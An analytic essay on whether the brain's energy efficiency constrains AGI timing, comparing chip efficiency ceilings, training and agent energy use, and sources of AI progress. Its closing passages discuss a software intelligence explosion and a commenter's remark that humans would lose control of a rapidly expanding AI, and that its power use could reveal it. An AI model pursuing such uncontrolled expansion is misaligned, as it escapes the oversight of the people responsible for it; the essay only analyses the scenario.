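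These opinions contradict the claim that the brain is near the Landauer limit, but not Cannell's narrower claim. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than 3 million times the Landauer limit. Cannell attributes most of that factor to noisy carriers and reliable wires, which is close to Kaplan's point about enlarging signals. The physicists did not consider whether a different irreversible machine could avoid these losses.

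### Near the limit of its own design

A cell has to signal with ions in salt water, at tens of millivolts, using parts that it can grow and repair. Under those constraints, the brain may be close to the best trade-off. Storing information locally, at the synapses, saves a lot of energy. Cannell calculated that a graphics chip simulating a brain would have to move 10¹⁵ bits about 3 centimeters for each step, which takes 3,000 joules by his wire formula. At 100 steps per second, that is 300 kilowatts. Many copies of the same network running at once on the chip can share this energy, but a single copy would use 30,000 times as much power as the brain.

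An engineer can copy that layout without copying the ions, so the relevant comparison for Cannell's argument about AGI is between the brain and the best irreversible computer of any design. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for ordinary chips gives a rough idea of the difference. On Cannell's figures, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per joule. If each counts as one 4-bit operation, the ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ is about 50 to 500 times higher. If each counts as an 8-bit operation, which takes four times the energy, the ceiling is about 12 to 120 times higher.

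The real advantage would be smaller, because the ceiling covers only arithmetic, while the brain's 10 watts also power its memory and long-distance communication. It could be larger for a machine with low-voltage wiring or less wasteful erasure, which the ceiling doesn't account for. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is far more than ordinary transistors seem able to provide. But if even part of the arithmetic gain carries over to a complete machine, conventional chips could match the brain's performance per joule and still improve by a factor of ten or more.

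## Has AI progress waited for the ceiling?

If AGI required chips near the efficiency ceiling, AI progress should have stalled well short of human ability while chips were still far below that ceiling. Progress had not stalled by 2026, when NVIDIA's Rubin was 170 to 310 times less efficient than the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated.

The year's most striking results were in mathematics. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and in December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the testing organization METR found that Claude Mythos Preview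 could handle software tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR can measure.

AI was less reliable at paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so one of the strongest models still fell short on most projects. Whether such systems count as AGI depends on the definition, but none needed reversible chips or other exotic hardware.

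### Training a model and raising a brain

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's peak efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their peak speed while drawing full power. The run then uses

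10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules

A 20-watt brain uses 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules in 30 years, about 9,400 times less. Cannell's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second lets us divide this gap into two parts.

| | Training run | Brain over 30 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ J | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ J | Run uses 9,400 times more |
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Run uses 100 to 1,000 times more |
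| Operations per joule | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ | Brain does 9 to 90 times more |

The division is rough because a synaptic operation is not the same as a 16-bit multiplication, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from how many operations training takes, not from inefficient chips. Even a chip that matched the brain's operations per joule would use at least 100 times a brain's energy on this run.

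The calculation covers only the chips. GPUs draw about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Adding the rest raises the total to about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 24,000 times what the brain uses in 30 years. The brain's total also leaves out the energy used by the evolution that gave it its initial structure.

Developers simply paid for the extra energy. The chips in this example would use about 50 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $5 million at 10 cents each. The run would also take up about 8,000 chip-years, which comes to $48 million if a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also puts energy at a small share of what developers have actually spent, 2–6% of the cost of training models such as GPT-4, far less than chips or staff.

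The power is not hard to find either. The run would take about four months on 25,000 H100s, which would draw 17.5 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could finish the same run in two days. Chips 100 times less efficient would have been a real obstacle, since they would have drawn 1.75 gigawatts for four months.

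A developer also trains a model once and can then copy it freely, while every human expert needs a separate education. The training run used as much energy as about 9,400 brains use in 30 years. If 10 million people use the model, each person's share is 5 kilowatt-hours.

### The energy of running a model

Running a trained model takes much less energy, though the amount varies widely with the task. According to IntuitionLabs' summary, a 2026 Microsoft Research study estimates 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot answer and 3.91 for a long one from a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model.

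Agents use far more because they read files, write and test code, and start further agents. Hunner (2026) cites an estimate by the programmer Simon Couch of about 1.3 kilowatt-hours a day for heavy use of the coding agent Claude Code. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives a higher figure, which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculated from session logs. His average day took 3.0 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 depending on how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed.

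| Task | Energy | Time a 20-watt brain takes to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chatbot answer | 0.31 Wh | 1 minute |
| Free chatbot answer, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 2 minutes |
| Long answer from a reasoning model | 3.9 Wh | 12 minutes |
| Hausfather's median coding session | 600 Wh | 30 hours |
| Couch's day of coding | 1,300 Wh | 65 hours |
| Hausfather's average day of coding | 3,000 Wh | 150 hours |

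Fast Company Middle East gives the energy use of Hausfather's median prompt as 150 kilowatt-hours, but the unit must be watt-hours, because the article also puts it at 600 times the energy use of a chatbot query.

Hausfather's 3.0 kilowatt-hours, spread over an eight-hour day, average 375 watts, about 19 times the power a brain uses. The agents may do more or less in that time than one programmer could, so this comparison doesn't measure their relative efficiency. The electricity costs about 30 cents a day. Cannell's 2022 forecast that early AGI would run on GPUs at roughly 1 kilowatt per agent has held up well.

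### Where the gains came from

Developers can get more out of training by buying more chips, using better chips or improving their methods. Only the gains from better chips depend on how close hardware is to its ceiling.

Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Faster chips therefore account for a little over a quarter of the growth.

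The split looks similar when measured in money. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute.

Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho, who also led the work on the CMOS ceiling, and other colleagues put many AI tests on a single scale and compared models' scores with the computing used to train them. According to Epoch AI, they found that the training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

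| Source | Gain per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 36% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 12% |
| Algorithms | 6 times | 52% |
| Combined | 31 times | 100% |

These trends cover different periods, and the figure for algorithms is the least certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute Yudkowsky cofounded, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to match a level already reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. But the share due to better chips is only 15% with the lowest of these figures and 7% with the highest. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms.

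Some evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, which published its record of pretraining loss in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

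| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but o1 and o3 scored higher because of their reinforcement learning. That training also takes computing, so not all of the improvement counts as algorithmic.

On the same day, Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the total includes reinforcement learning. On comparable chips, most of these models therefore needed less energy than the worked example. A commenter on that post pointed out that the strongest models may have used more operations, since McCandlish said only "most". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*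 (2026) reports that McCandlish also said computing remains an important basis for AI development.

Hardware and algorithms also depend on each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, beats the older LSTM design by more as models get larger. Without big machines, the invention would have been worth less. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below 50% once one counts the extra computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

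labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

so doubling the computing for experiments speeds up progress by 37%.

The table therefore understates how much hardware has contributed to AI. But these effects require more computing, which a company can get by buying more chips of the same kind. Developers did not slow down to wait for more efficient chips. As of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, while Epoch AI estimated that chip efficiency was improving by about 40% a year.

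### Does energy belong in the definition of AGI?

Daniel Kokotajlo's objection under *Brain Efficiency*, that AGI is defined by what it can do at any cost, fits this record well. He went further and called energy efficiency irrelevant to predicting AGI. He wrote that one could say cheese efficiency matters in the same sense, because an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese per second would not be viable. A design a billion times less efficient than the brain would be a problem, but one a thousand times less efficient would not.

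Cannell agreed with both numbers and wondered what they were disagreeing about. Neither of them considered a factor of 1,000 an obstacle, and developers accepted a 10,000-fold gap in training.

They also disagreed about how developers would reach AGI. Kokotajlo thought that scaling up models on huge supercomputers was more likely to succeed than finding insights that would make 1,000 GPUs enough. Cannell considered knowledge the main obstacle. Each was partly right, since algorithms and spending both contributed far more than better chips did. The example run uses about 70 times the energy of Cannell's imagined month on 1,000 GPUs, so developers evidently used more electricity to make up for some of the knowledge they lacked.

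Cannell's replies in that exchange make the timing claim much milder than it first appears. Cannell told Kokotajlo that brain efficiency was an argument for expecting AGI soon, because an efficient brain can't be doing much more computation than a current GPU. He also described the end of Moore's Law as a series of barriers, each of which stops one kind of machine:

- The end of Dennard scaling stopped conventional processors that do one thing at a time.
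- The end of improvements in switching energy will stop GPUs.
- Brain-like chips that combine memory and processing can go further, until parts can shrink no more.
- Only reversible and quantum computers can improve beyond that point.

Cannell expected early AGI to run on GPUs and later AGI to run on brain-like chips. On this account, AGI would arrive around the second barrier, with only the limit on size left to reach. Cannell does not appear to have published a reassessment that considers the AI systems of 2026.

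### Cause or coincidence?

The best defense of the claim is that it concerns practical AGI, cheap enough to use widely, and that highly capable AI did arrive as transistor scaling slowed. The industry expects only about a twofold gain in gate efficiency by the late 2030s, so 2026 is late in the history of Moore's Law.

Earlier improvements in efficiency were necessary. ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, performed 1.3 million 64-bit operations per joule. If 16-bit operations took one-sixteenth as much energy, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on it would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours and cost more than $130 billion in electricity alone. No one could have trained such a model in the 1990s, whatever they knew about algorithms.

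But this explains only why AI didn't come much earlier, not why it would have to wait until chips neared their ceiling. It also doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is. If the brain were a million times less efficient, the same training run would still have cost $5 million in electricity on the same chips.

The recent pace of AI progress also suggests that a limit on energy efficiency isn't holding it back. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. If such a limit were holding AI back, progress should have slowed as improvement in transistors did.

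In any case, the overlap in timing is weak evidence that the brain's efficiency determined the timing of AI progress, because a coincidence wouldn't be very surprising. Koomey's growth rates imply that computing efficiency rose by about 12 orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2026. If the efficiency AGI requires was equally likely to fall in any of those orders of magnitude, the chance that it would fall in the last two, which chips have gained since about 2009, is one in six.

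### What the ceiling would still limit

Even if the ceiling doesn't determine when AGI arrives, it affects how many AI workers the world can run and what each one costs. AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, which is roughly the power that 1.5 billion human brains use. The table shows how many agents that capacity could support if each one now needs Cannell's 1 kilowatt and the whole machine becomes more efficient by the stated factor. It assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

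| Improvement in hardware | Power per agent | Agents on 30 gigawatts | Electricity per agent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 W | 30 million | $880 |
| 2 times (industry roadmap) | 500 W | 60 million | $440 |
| 10 times (Frank and Edwards) | 100 W | 300 million | $88 |
| 207 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.8 W | 6.2 billion | $4 |

The last row is optimistic because the 207-fold estimate leaves out memory, and the costs in every row leave out the chips.

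Computing affects how well agents perform as well as how many can run. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that agents do better on a task when they can use more computing, and that newer models benefit more. A company with a fixed supply of power therefore has to choose between many agents and fewer, more capable ones.

Better algorithms can loosen this constraint. If the computing needed to train a model to a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall 216-fold in three years, slightly more than the 207-fold gain left in ordinary chips. The gains look smaller for running agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8, and at that rate a 207-fold gain would take nine years. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, cites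 a similar pattern for small models on personal computers. Their useful output per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

The most important question for a takeoff is whether software could keep improving after AI takes over AI research, with hardware fixed. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, explains a common way to model this. The outcome depends on

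r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. Progress slows if r is below 1, because the researchers don't improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Davidson's illustrative chart, the accelerating curves rise steeply within five to eight months, which is too soon to design and manufacture a new generation of chips.

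Estimates of r from past data may be too high, because some algorithms work better on larger training runs, and runs have been growing. In an example Davidson gives with invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the new ones, a gain of only 2.5 times. With hardware fixed, only the smaller gain is available. Davidson suspects that the correction is small in practice and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

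Energy would matter more as a takeoff went on. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* concluded that an AI could grow to the equivalent of about a billion human brains and would then have to expand the world's electricity supply. Another replied that humans would lose control long before that point. They agreed more about detection, since a project that needed so much power could hardly hide its use from electricity companies.

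A billion agents at 1 kilowatt each would need a terawatt, about 33 times the capacity of AI data centers in late 2025. If chips reached the ceiling, a 207-fold gain in efficiency, the same agents would need about 5 gigawatts, a sixth of that capacity.
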